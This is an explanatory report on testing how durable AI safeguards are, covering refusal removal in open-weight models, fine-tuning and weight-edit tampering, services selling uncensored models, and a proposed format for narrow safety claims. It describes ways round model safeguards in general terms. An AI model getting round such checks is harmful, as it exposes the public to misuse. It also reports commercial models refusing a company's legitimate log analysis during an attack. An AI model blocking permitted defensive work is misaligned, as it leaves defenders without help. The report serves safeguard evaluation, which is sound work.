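The score is a model's accuracy on the WMDP questions multiplied by its rate of compliance with a separate set of dangerous requests. The safety gap is the increase in this score when the model's refusals are removed. A model with 85% accuracy that complies with 5% of requests scores 0.04. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 95%, it scores 0.81.

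FAR.AI tested Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size from about 55% to 85%, and removing the refusals barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, but compliance reached up to 95% after the refusals were removed. The product of accuracy and compliance then rose steadily with size. With refusals intact, it stayed low at almost every size, so the largest model would have looked about as safe as the smallest on a standard safety test.

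The product is only a rough guide. A model that knows nothing but complies with everything would score about 0.25 by guessing the WMDP answers. Accuracy can also depend on the prompt format, as the re-tests of TAR showed, and a model may be worse at actual dangerous tasks than at the questions that stand in for them. The toolkit is most useful for showing a developer how much of a good safety score comes from refusals, which a user can remove.

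### Open-weight releases since gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported tests of the model after tampering. The other organisations may have run such tests without publishing them.

In July 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models and reported tests of both with refusals suppressed. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its tests of weapons knowledge and cybersecurity. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) each conclude that the model adds no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

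This is more than most developers had reported a year earlier, but outsiders can't check it because the model cards give no scores for the versions without refusals. They do give dozens of ordinary benchmark scores, to a tenth of a percentage point. The company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but it describes only training the models to comply, while OpenAI trained its model both to comply and to get better at dangerous tasks. OpenAI's training raised biology scores partly by adding skill, so a biology test that only removes refusals could miss some of what an attacker can achieve.

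According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, hundreds of copies of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before releasing weights.

### Cost, standards and completeness

Developers can reasonably object that adaptive tests are expensive, hard to standardise and never end. Casper and colleagues agree that testing every tampering attack isn't practical, and that researchers don't yet know which attack configurations are redundant. But a test can refute a claim without being exhaustive. Wei and colleagues spent less than $36, and many of Nasr and colleagues' searches succeeded within 100 queries. A developer that can't run even tests on this scale can limit its claim to the attacks it has tried.

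The objection about standards is stronger. An adaptive attack is tailored to one defence, so someone choosing between two filters can't directly compare success rates from different attacks. Fixed suites are better for comparing filters and for checking that an update hasn't made a model worse. A compromise is to fix the search procedure and its budget but let the attacks vary, as in the AgentDojo experiments above and in TamperBench's search over fine-tuning settings. Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to treat such a procedure as the target, because a defence can be built to beat one search method just as it can be built to beat a list of prompts.

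No amount of testing can guarantee that the worst behaviour has been found. The November framework suggests that tampering tests give "tighter upper bounds" on a model's worst behaviour. Because tampering is usually the stronger attack, these tests may give a rough upper estimate of the worst behaviour that users can elicit with prompts alone. For attackers who can also tamper, they give only another lower bound. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

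Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How strong this evidence is depends on who attacked the defence, for how long, with what access and with what incentive to succeed. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend time attacking their own defences by hand, since the designer often knows best where the weak points are. They then advise publishing the code so that others can try, which is useful because designers may not try very hard to break their own work.

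## Judging how much an assumption matters

A developer who tests a safeguard against adaptive attackers will usually find at least one compliance assumption that an attacker can break. Some people argue that a safeguard offers no security if a known change defeats it. Others reply that most attackers use whatever tools are readily available, so anything that makes misuse harder reduces harm.

### Claims that nothing could refute

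*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) quotes two influential versions of the first view. The computer scientist Fred Schneider wrote that a secure system must withstand all possible attacks, even those "unknown to the defender". A well-known textbook tells readers to expect that attackers "can (and will) use any means they can". The usual justification is that many computer attacks cost almost nothing, so somebody will carry out any attack that is possible.

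Herley objects that no observation could refute such a standard, because a system that has never been breached may still be breached later. He had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't disprove the claim that such passwords are insecure, since someone could guess his tomorrow. Similarly, no amount of harmless use can refute the view that a safeguard with a known bypass is worthless. By contrast, one successful attack refutes the claim that a safeguard is sufficient.

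The argument also counts against people who say that a weak safeguard "improves security". If users with and without the safeguard fare equally well, its supporters can answer that the relevant attack hasn't happened yet. (Passengers on a ship with lifeboats do no better than others until the ship sinks.) Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference:

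> Outcome(with the safeguard | conditions) is better than Outcome(without it | conditions).

If the conditions hold and the outcomes are the same, the claim is false. For refusals in an open-weight model, the conditions might be that people run the released weights unaltered and have no other model that would answer.

Such a test is practical only for common harms. Herley notes that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, a test would require tracking millions of users for several years. If a safeguard halved that rate, a study with conventional error rates (5% false positives and 80% power) would need about 47 million user-years in each group. Researchers can measure how friction affects spam or fraud, but for rare disasters they have to reason from what attackers can do and are likely to do.

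### What attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) compared academic attacks on machine learning with the attacks that companies see in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. A security company also gave them about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 on which its phishing detector had been uncertain. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the others, attackers had used decades-old tricks.

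This sample would miss the most successful attacks, because a page that fooled the detector completely wouldn't have left it uncertain. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they could not yet prove the claim in their title. Their advice that threat models should count human effort as well as computing doesn't depend on that claim. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Counting only queries would hide any extra time the winners spent.

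Researchers still use this argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) uses it to argue that resource-intensive defences aren't worthwhile for software that detects network intrusions. The argument is fairly strong there, because outsiders normally can't inspect such a detector or send it queries. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute its gradients, so for such models the argument depends only on attackers' habits.

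Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, offer an economic explanation of those habits. They ask why most people who ignore security advice come to no harm, and they model attackers who want money and attack many people at once. The expected profit from an attack on *N* people is

> profit = (1 − s) · Σ p_i · G_i − C(N).

Here *p_i* is the chance that the attack works on person *i*, *G_i* is what the attacker would gain from that person, *s* is the chance that a bank or other service blocks the fraud, and *C(N)* is the cost of the whole attack. Attackers give up an attack that loses money overall, even if it would work on some people.

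Suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack works on one person in a million. If 100 attackers try it, they have to share the proceeds, so each can expect a hundred-millionth of an account's value for every person attacked. Most of these bad passwords therefore never lead to a theft.

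Florêncio and Herley say that their model leaves out attackers who pursue a particular person or act out of curiosity, revenge or a desire for fame. Their model also depends on victims differing from one another. People have different dogs, so the attacker has to start again with each person. By contrast, everyone who downloads an AI model gets the same weights, so an edit that removes the safeguard from one copy will work on every other copy.

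Recent studies mostly find that criminals choose easy methods. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied online communities of cybercriminals, including 97,895 forum threads from after ChatGPT's release, according to CoinGeek. Most of those who adopted AI used mainstream products. Beginners found AI coding tools less useful than ready-made scripts, and the researchers saw encouraging evidence that guardrails were having an effect. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) similarly describes criminals using AI to speed up routine work such as writing phishing messages. Sophos' *AI in the underground* adds that many of criminals' claims about their use of AI are unconfirmed.

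Other security companies describe criminals who have already got round the safeguards. Group-IB (2026) reports that criminals can rent language models without the usual safeguards, as they would rent any other software. Cisco Talos, a threat research group, argued in August 2026 that attackers mostly don't need to remove safeguards, because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. These companies sell protection against cybercrime, so they have a reason to stress the danger. But Hughes and colleagues left out organised crime groups and states, and published in March 2026, before the release of some of the open-weight models that now worry security companies.

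The two accounts are compatible. A beginner who prefers ready-made scripts is unlikely to learn to edit a model's weights, but may well use a model that someone else has edited.

### Whether one person's work can be shared

Suppose 10,000 people want to misuse a model and 1% of them can remove its safeguard. If each has to do it alone, 100 get past the safeguard and it stops the other 9,900. Once somebody publishes an altered copy, up to all 10,000 can use it. In general, if *N* people want to misuse the model, a share *q* can alter it, and a share *r* of the rest can find and run a published copy, the number who get past is

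> N · [q + (1 − q) · r].

If only a tenth of the others manage to use the copy, the number rises from 100 to 1,090. The typical attacker's skill then matters much less than how easy the copy is to find and run.

A modified model can become public even if few of the people able to make one would share it. If each of *n* capable people has an independent 3% chance of publishing the result, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.97^*n*, or 95% for 100 people. A safeguard that cuts the number of capable people to 50 lowers that chance to 78%, and one that cuts it to ten lowers it to 26%. Making modification harder can therefore delay or prevent sharing, but only if very few people remain able to do it. Someone may also publish a modified model without misusing it themselves. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a free tool for removing refusals, calls them "censorship" and says that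 removing them just turns a model into "an answering machine".

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, separates attacks that take hardly any more effort as the number of victims grows from attacks that need fresh effort for each victim. One can sort safeguards in a similar way, by how much work each additional attacker still has to do.

| What the attacker does | What one person can share | What the next person still has to do | What the defender can do afterwards |
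|---|---|---|---|
| Removes refusals from an open-weight model | The altered weights | Download and run them, or pay someone who does | Ask websites to remove copies |
| Supplies the start of a hosted model's reply | The opening text | Paste it in | Block supplied openings |
| Strips a cloak from a picture | The purifier | Run it on each picture | Nothing for pictures already copied |
| Guesses a password where the account locks after a few failures | A list of common passwords | Find the right one for each account | Lock accounts and warn their owners |
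| Makes a biological weapon | Written instructions | Get materials and succeed in the laboratory | Control the sale of materials |

Friction is most useful in the last two rows, because the next person still has much of the work to do after sharing. It is least useful in the first row, where the next person has little to do and the developer can't recall the copies.

### Altered models in circulation

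People already share altered models on a large scale. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) had put the number of models there explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards at about 7,000. Stokel-Walker's Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (November 2026) reported that the site had hosted more than 6,500 models in July with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". The three counts use different labels, so they don't show that the number fell.

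They also don't show how many people misuse the models. Several entries may be versions of the same model, and a label doesn't prove that the removal worked. In one uploader's own tests, an altered model still refused 7.5% of harmful requests, though someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one copy that works.

Hugging Face forbids models designed for unauthorised access or malicious code, and in early October it removed one marketed for offensive hacking. Other models from the same uploader stayed up, as did similar ones from other people. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but said this was different from making the results available to everyone. A takedown can lower *r*, but only among people who haven't yet downloaded a copy.

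A commercial service reduces the work still further, because customers don't need a powerful computer or the skill to edit weights. SUN MEDIA's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a September news report from Taiwan, describes a start-up called Abliteration that removed the refusals from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released only the month before. The start-up says its version keeps the original's reasoning and programming abilities. The service costs $20 a month, according to Mills (2026), *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*.

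The service still refuses to produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Like any host, its operator can enforce those limits on its customers, and it could also monitor for misuse. Someone who runs an altered model at home avoids both the limits and the monitoring. Casper reports that offenders who make sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because they can run them offline, where there are few opportunities for moderation.

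The available models are also becoming more capable. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, with its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request. Evidence from early 2026 that criminals benefited little from AI may not apply to models like this.

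### Where weak protection still helps

Many people lose a safeguard by accident. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a chat model's refusals. Compressing the model or adding one stray space to the chat template can do the same. A company that adapts a model for customer service isn't searching for the most damaging change, so the usual rule of judging a safeguard by its worst case doesn't apply to accidents. A tester should instead measure how often common changes break the safeguard and how badly.

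A safeguard that an expert could remove in an hour might easily pass that test. It would then protect the company's customers but do nothing about a published copy that someone had altered on purpose. Easily removed watermarks likewise work on people who aren't trying to avoid them. Evidence about accidents doesn't support a claim that a safeguard will stop attackers.

Delay can also be valuable if defenders use the time. Even if a commercial version without refusals appears within about a month, software companies may be able to fix some of the flaws the model could exploit. Delay is worth much less if the harm depends on knowledge that stays dangerous for decades.

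Friction also burdens legitimate users, mostly those who don't try to avoid it. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that when the company asked commercial models to help analyse its logs, their safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which delayed its response, according to Cisco Talos. Few organisations could have switched so quickly. If attackers can easily get a model that doesn't refuse, stricter refusals in other models may hinder defenders more than attackers.

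How much friction helps also depends on how many successes it takes to cause the harm. Stopping 9,900 of 10,000 spammers prevents most of the spam. But suppose each person who gets past a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. Stopping 9,900 of 10,000 people then lowers the chance of at least one disaster from almost certain to 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%. If each person's chance is one in a million, the total risk falls from about 1% to 0.01%, so the safeguard again removes 99% of it. The people who can alter a model may also be better than the rest at the later steps, in which case the safeguard mostly stops people who would have failed anyway.

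### Safeguards outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that developers are wrong to look for safety in the model itself. Their main example is a phishing email, which may contain nothing more suspicious than an urgent deadline and a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input. To refuse every request for a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. An attacker can therefore misuse a model without breaking any of its safeguards, and even perfect resistance to tampering wouldn't prevent this.

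They recommend putting most defences, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, where attackers use the output. They also want evaluators to measure *marginal risk*, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. They judge the marginal risk from open models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically and substantial for sexual images made without consent.

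A broken assumption matters less if another defence still prevents the harm, but that defence has its own assumptions. For example, an email scanner protects only people whose mail passes through it, and one built to catch clumsy mass mailings may miss messages that a model has tailored to each reader.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for material such as sexual abuse images of children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should always refuse to make it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues more broadly that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. The data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* is a good example of a measure that belongs in the model, since it doesn't depend on judging the user's purpose.

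Their examples are also out of date. In 2024, they could say that the hard parts of making a biological weapon were getting materials and doing the lab work, because the information was already online. Those parts are still hard, but OpenAI's modified gpt-oss has since scored above a human expert baseline on long-form questions about biological threats. Their low estimate for vulnerabilities came before open-weight models could write browser exploits. Marginal risk changes with each new model, so an old estimate can't show that an assumption is unimportant today.

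They see one clear advantage in hosted models, because the provider can look for misuse afterwards. Someone who runs a downloaded model leaves the provider no requests to examine. An investigator can review hundreds of requests from one hosted account, while a model usually has to judge a request as it arrives. The threat of suspension or prosecution may also deter some users. Even if users can eventually talk a model out of refusing, the refusal may help because the provider can notice the failed attempts.

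### Questions for sorting assumptions

An evaluator with a long list of compliance assumptions can ask the following questions about each one, roughly in this order.

1. If someone breaks the assumption, what still prevents the harm? If another defence does, the evaluator should examine that defence's assumptions next. If nothing does, the assumption is probably important.
2. Can one person break it for everyone else? If so, the relevant attacker is the most skilled person who might publish the result, and surveys of ordinary criminals say little about the risk.
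3. How much work does a shared result leave for the next person? Running a program on each picture is little work, but growing a pathogen is a great deal.
4. Can the defender repair the safeguard after someone shares a way round it? A host can update its server, while a publisher of weights can't change copies that people already have.
5. How many successes does it take to cause serious harm? If one is enough, even a large fall in the number of attackers may leave too much risk.
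6. Do honest users break the assumption by accident? If they do, it needs testing under common changes even if no attacker would bother with it.
7. Whom does the safeguard obstruct while it works? An assumption that only honest users meet may leave them with most of the cost and little of the protection.

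## Writing the claim and the tests behind it

Once evaluators know which assumptions matter, they have to state them in the claim. No safe withstands every burglar, so certifiers specify the kind of burglar a safe is tested against. Their TL-15 rating, which *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* offers as a model for AI safeguards, certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

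### What a safe's rating states

The rating comes from Underwriters Laboratories' *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), a current US standard. An equipment guide from the US Naval Facilities Engineering Service Center lists the tools for a TL-15 test: hand tools, lock picks, portable power tools, grinding points, drills up to half an inch across and devices that apply pressure. The tests add power saws at the next level (TL-30), cutting torches at TRTL-30 and nitroglycerine at TXTL-60X6. A TL-15 test covers only the door side of the safe, so a buyer who expects burglars to cut through the back needs a rating that ends in X6, which covers all six sides.

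According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled testers succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of at least six square inches, and the clock runs only while their tools are working on the safe. The same vendor's *UL Rated Safes* adds that testers study the engineering drawings first, so the rating does not depend on keeping the design secret. The Navy guide and KL Security's *UL 687 Burglary Safe* confuse the time limit by giving it in man-minutes, since two people working for 15 minutes use 30 man-minutes. A claim should define its units to avoid this confusion.

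Readers can also miss what a claim leaves out. The label on a Class 6 government filing cabinet lists ratings of 20 man-hours against surreptitious entry and 30 man-minutes against covert entry. It doesn't mention forced entry, because the specification has no forced-entry test for that class. Someone who didn't know this could assume the cabinet also resists force.

Software differs from safes in several ways that weaken the comparison. A safe that holds out for fifteen minutes is useful if an alarm brings a guard, but nobody interrupts a person fine-tuning a downloaded model at home, so a time limit there measures only the attacker's expense. Anyone can use a copy of an altered model, whereas a burglar has to break into each safe separately. Safes also respond to tools fairly predictably. If a safe has resisted a drill, drilling the same holes in a different order won't open it, but shuffling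 the training data was enough to defeat RepNoise.

Safes do become obsolete. The Navy guide describes a type of combination lock that protected US secrets for over 30 years, until new technology made it vulnerable and the Defense Department began replacing it. A model's publisher can't replace every copy that way. Models do have one advantage in testing, because all unmodified copies are identical, whereas a safe's rating depends on the factory building each safe like the one that passed.

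### A form for the claim

To be usable, a claim that harm(*a*) ≤ *t* for every attack *a* in the claimed set *A* also needs a budget *B* for the attacker and a floor *u* on the ability the model keeps. It needs the budget because, as Casper and colleagues point out, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this laborious. It needs the floor because an attacker gains little from a model that no longer works.

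> For every attack *a* in *A* with cost(*a*) ≤ *B* and ability(*a*) ≥ *u*: harm(*a*) ≤ *t*.

A larger budget allows more attacks, so it can only raise the highest harm. Raising the floor excludes attacks, which can only lower the highest harm, so a developer can make a claim look stronger by choosing a high floor. If the floor is 90% of the original model's score, an attack that reduces the score by 12% doesn't count, even though many attackers would accept that loss. The floor should therefore be based on what the harmful task requires. If nobody knows that, the developer can report results at several floors.

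Written out in full, the claim has nine fields:

1. **Behaviour protected:** the harmful output or ability, how testers score it and the highest acceptable value.
2. **Attacker's access:** the weights, a hosted interface or only the finished text.
3. **Tools in scope:** the kinds of attack that the claim covers.
4. **Budget:** money, skilled labour and computing, in units that others can convert.
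5. **Number of runs:** how often testers repeated each attack, and whether they report the highest result or an average.
6. **Settings searched:** the ranges they tried and how they chose them.
7. **Ability kept:** the floor *u*, and the test that measures it.
8. **Exclusions:** attacks outside the claim, with those that succeeded listed separately from those that nobody tried.
9. **Expiry:** a date, and any events that end the claim sooner.

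Fields 5 and 6 describe the tested set, and the others define the developer's claim. The distinction in field 8 matters because "weight edits are out of scope" could mean either that nobody tried one or that the first attempt worked.

The table rewrites three broad claims in this form. All the figures and results in it are invented.

| Field | "The model resists fine-tuning" | "The model refuses harmful requests" | "AI text can be detected" |
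|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour protected | Accuracy on hazardous biology questions stays at or below 35% | Harmful answers to at most 3% of 300 test requests | Detector finds at least 90% of marked passages and flags at most 1% of human ones |
| Access | Weights | Hosted interface that rejects supplied openings | Finished text, without the key or the detector |
| Tools | Supervised fine-tuning of all the weights or a small added set | Any prompt, and any sampling setting the host allows | Copying, and replacing up to 5% of words |
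| Budget | 2,000 steps of 32 examples; $500 per run | 200 attempts per request; $5,000 in total | Ten minutes of editing per passage |
| Runs | Five per setting, highest reported | One success in 200 attempts counts | 2,000 marked passages and 2,000 human ones |
| Settings | 40 combinations of learning rate, schedule, optimiser and data | Three temperatures, four automated attacks and ten human attackers | Default sampling; English prose of at least 400 tokens |
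| Ability kept | 80% of the original score on general tests with written answers | Answer specific enough to act on | Passage keeps its meaning |
| Exclusions | Weight edits (succeeded); documents in the prompt (untested) | Downloaded copies; hijacked agents (both untested) | Rewriting by another model (succeeded); computer code (untested) |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or the first published success within budget | 1 March 2027, or any change to the model, filter or interface | 1 June 2027, or any change to the sampler or detector |

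Few people will read nine fields, so the developer also needs a short version. For the first claim it might be:

> In 200 fine-tuning runs costing up to $500 each, no attack raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions above 35% while keeping 80% of the model's general ability. Editing the weights without training does defeat the safeguard.

The second sentence matters at least as much as the first, and a developer who moved it to an appendix would mislead most readers. Even the first sentence makes only a modest claim, because an attack that works almost half the time could still fail all five runs in a setting.

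The refusal claim is weak in a different way because a fifth automated attack might work better than the four tested. If 6 of the 300 requests got a harmful answer, the rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 4%. That interval accounts only for random variation in which requests the testers drew, not for a better attack. The claim also no longer applies if the company publishes the weights.

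### Tests in order of cost

A developer can avoid wasting money by starting with the cheapest test that could refute the claim.

| Test | What to do with the wording if the safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| The developer's own attack, unchanged | Withdraw the result until someone explains why it doesn't repeat |
| The same attack with new seeds | Replace "resists" with the highest score and the share of runs that succeeded |
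| The same attack in standard software | Withdraw the claim for this kind of attack, and check the original code for faults |
| A search over settings | Lower the budget if every successful setting costs more than the new limit; otherwise withdraw the claim for this kind of attack |
| Other kinds of attack | Replace general terms such as "tamper-resistant" with the attacks that the safeguard did withstand, and name the one that worked |
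| An outside team | Publish the result, repair the safeguard if possible and start again from the first test |

The first four tests can be cheap. If one run costs $10 (an invented figure), five seeds cost $50, five more runs in standard software cost another $50, and a search over 40 settings costs $400. Most of the expense is the engineer's time. The last two tests cost much more because they need people who can invent attacks.

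The best of 40 results from the search may be partly luck, so the tester should score that same trained model again on new questions. Rescoring removes any advantage the model got from guessing well on the original test questions, which wouldn't help an attacker. It preserves any advantage from training that happened to go well, which the tester should count because an attacker would keep that model.

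A failure justifies narrowing the claim only if attacks outside the narrower claim take the attacker extra money or effort. If the successful attack cost $2,000, "Resists attacks costing less than $500" is a reasonable revision. "Resists fine-tuning without a gradual start" isn't, because an attacker can add a gradual start at no extra expense or effort. A developer who keeps narrowing the claim to exclude each successful attack will end up with a claim that is true of the attacks that failed and perhaps of no others. The narrowed claim therefore needs to be tested against new attacks that played no part in the narrowing.

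The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gives the most detailed advice on the outside team. It recommends choosing people for their ability to succeed, rewarding success and protecting the team from legal action. The team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. If it has less time or expertise than an attacker, the developer can compensate by giving it more access or splitting the task into parts. If the real task is too dangerous to attempt, the substitute should be at least as easy. Failure at a harder task proves very little, but a team that can't manage an easier one would probably fail at the real task too.

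### What the guidance requires

The institute's document, NIST AI 800-1, is a set of voluntary US guidelines, with a second public draft dated January 2025. It recommends testing what a model can do by getting the best performance possible through prompts, surrounding software and fine-tuning. If attackers could still put in more effort than evaluators did, the draft says evaluators should "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results". It also suggests a margin of safety between the risk estimated before release and the real-world risk expected afterwards, partly because attackers keep learning after release. It gives no formula for either adjustment, so two careful evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same test.

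European guidance has more legal weight. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies with the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the EU AI Act. The European Commission calls the code voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

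Companies that sign the code's Safety and Security chapter commit to mitigations that "ensure the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The mitigations must be robust enough against adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning or jailbreaking, for the way the company releases the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the chapter's appendix on elicitation requires evaluators to use at least state-of-the-art methods that match both what people trying to misuse the model could do and how people will use it. Examples include fine-tuning, better agent software and more computation per answer.

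"State of the art" is a useful standard because it rises as attacks improve, though a company and a regulator may disagree about whether it included a particular attack on the day of the test. Matching the attacker also depends on choosing the right attacker, which for published weights is the most skilled person who might share an altered copy.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, comes closest to asking for a written claim. Developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, and the institute considers it valuable to include "the threat actors being considered and any assumptions being made". They then describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment and decide whether all this is enough. The institute wants third parties to collect or assess some of the evidence, and developers to consider publishing their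 justification, with redactions if necessary. Two of its three categories of safeguard work poorly for published weights, because the developer can't control who uses the model or update the copies people already have.

Academic advice is older and stricter about the attacks themselves. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked developers of defences to specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, to adapt attacks to the defence and to release their code. They wrote mainly about image classifiers, but one of their checks also works well for durable safeguards. An attack that can change a picture without limit should always succeed, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. The equivalent for a safeguard is to remove the limit on fine-tuning. Enough fine-tuning should undo any safeguard, so an attack that still fails after very long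 training probably has a bug.

Qi and colleagues applied similar standards to open-weight models. They wrote that "claims of durability should be clear about which modifications they are designed for". They also asked for repeated runs with different seeds and for several measures of safety.

The official documents are most useful for describing the attacker's resources and for reassessment, and the academic ones for finding weak attacks. A developer needs both, but neither group establishes how many runs or settings are enough. Official advice is also still developing. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need, and its plans to develop them with industry.

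### Recording assumptions in a safety case

A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about deploying AI. In a post on its template for cyber risk, the UK AI Security Institute says it divides the total risk into separate scenarios, each with an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. It then supports its claims about each scenario with arguments based on evidence. The institute found that writing out the argument made disagreements easier to spot and helped show where the argument might fail for future systems.

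In such a case, an assumption needs its own entry naming whoever has to monitor it. The two entries below are invented and continue the earlier examples.

| Entry | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The server rejects supplied openings | No fine-tuning attack under $500 defeats the safeguard |
| Kind of condition | Enforced | Costly to break |
| Evidence | Test of the live interface on 1 December 2026 | 200 fine-tuning runs |
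| Who monitors it | The engineer in charge of the interface | A named researcher outside the release team |
| How | An automated request every hour | A monthly search for new attacks, which the researcher then tries |
| What ends it | One accepted opening | One success within the budget |
| What happens next | Switch the feature off and repeat the tests | Withdraw the claim, warn users and reconsider the next release |

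The last row shows why the same monitoring is less useful for published weights. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer whose red team estimates how much effort it takes to evade an AI assistant's safeguards. The developer then uses an "uplift model" to calculate how much that effort would discourage real misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, adds that new ways round the safeguards will appear after release. The developer must therefore keep measuring the risk, for example through a programme that pays people to report jailbreaks, and respond if it becomes unacceptable.

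A simple calculation shows how much depends on that response. If new bypasses become public every *m* days on average, and the developer takes *d* days to close each one, then the share of time with an open bypass is about

> *d* / *m*, as long as *d* is much smaller than *m*.

If attackers find a bypass every 30 days and the developer takes three days to fix each one, a hosted model is exposed about a tenth of the time. Published weights stay exposed from the first bypass onward. Their safety case therefore has to hold without repairs, with the margin of safety in place before release.

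Some changes that matter will happen outside the company. The UK AI Security Institute mentions that new agent software and newly discovered ways to circumvent safeguards could affect what users can get from a model. An expiry date alone would not cover these developments, so the form also has room for events. The Navy guide applies the same principle to physical changes, so drilling a hole in an approved security container ends its approval for classified documents. Likewise, a fine-tuned or compressed model needs its own tests before anyone repeats the claim made about the original.

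### Whether policymakers can use narrow claims

A minister deciding whether a company may release a model wants to know if it is safe. The minister may find an answer about 2,000 steps of 32 examples useless, and would be partly right, because technical detail can hide bad news and no list of narrow claims can settle the decision by itself.

Broad claims are easier to read but may no longer hold by the time a decision based on them takes effect. TAR's developers had to change "thousands" of steps to "hundreds" within a year. A rule based on the original claim would have protected people less than its drafters thought.

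A narrow claim about a safe can support a simple rule for using it. According to the Navy guide, the Defense Department allows up to $50,000 in a TL-15 safe and requires at least a TL-30 for more. It bars classified documents from burglary-resistant safes because theft of money and secret copying of documents are different threats. The officer who buys the safe doesn't need to know about attack tools such as carbide drills, because testers have already established what the safe withstands and policymakers have decided how much protection each use requires.

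AI has no such scale yet, and one is hard to build because the test results are unstable. But a scale can start with an easy level and add harder ones later. When UL revised its standard for home safes, it kept the old requirement, a five-minute attack by one technician with hand tools, as level one. UL's *Residential Security Container Standard Revised* describes how it then added harder levels, beginning with a ten-minute attack by two technicians with more aggressive tools. For AI safeguards, the first level could cover accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning and compression. Many companies would find that level useful even if determined attackers could still defeat the safeguards.

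Companies that build on someone else's model also need to know what a safety claim covers. CDT (2024), a US technology policy non-profit, asked the government to help developers tell these companies how uncertain it is that the developers' safety tests still apply to what the companies build. If a developer says only that its model is robust, a bank can't judge whether the tests covered the bank's fine-tuning. Narrow claims also make it easier to hold developers to account, because if a claim states a budget and a threshold, an outsider can show when it is false.

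Policymakers should assume that any attack excluded from a safety claim works until someone provides evidence that it doesn't. A developer who wants credit for resisting weight edits would then have to test against them, and one who leaves the exclusions blank would get credit only for the attacks listed as tested.
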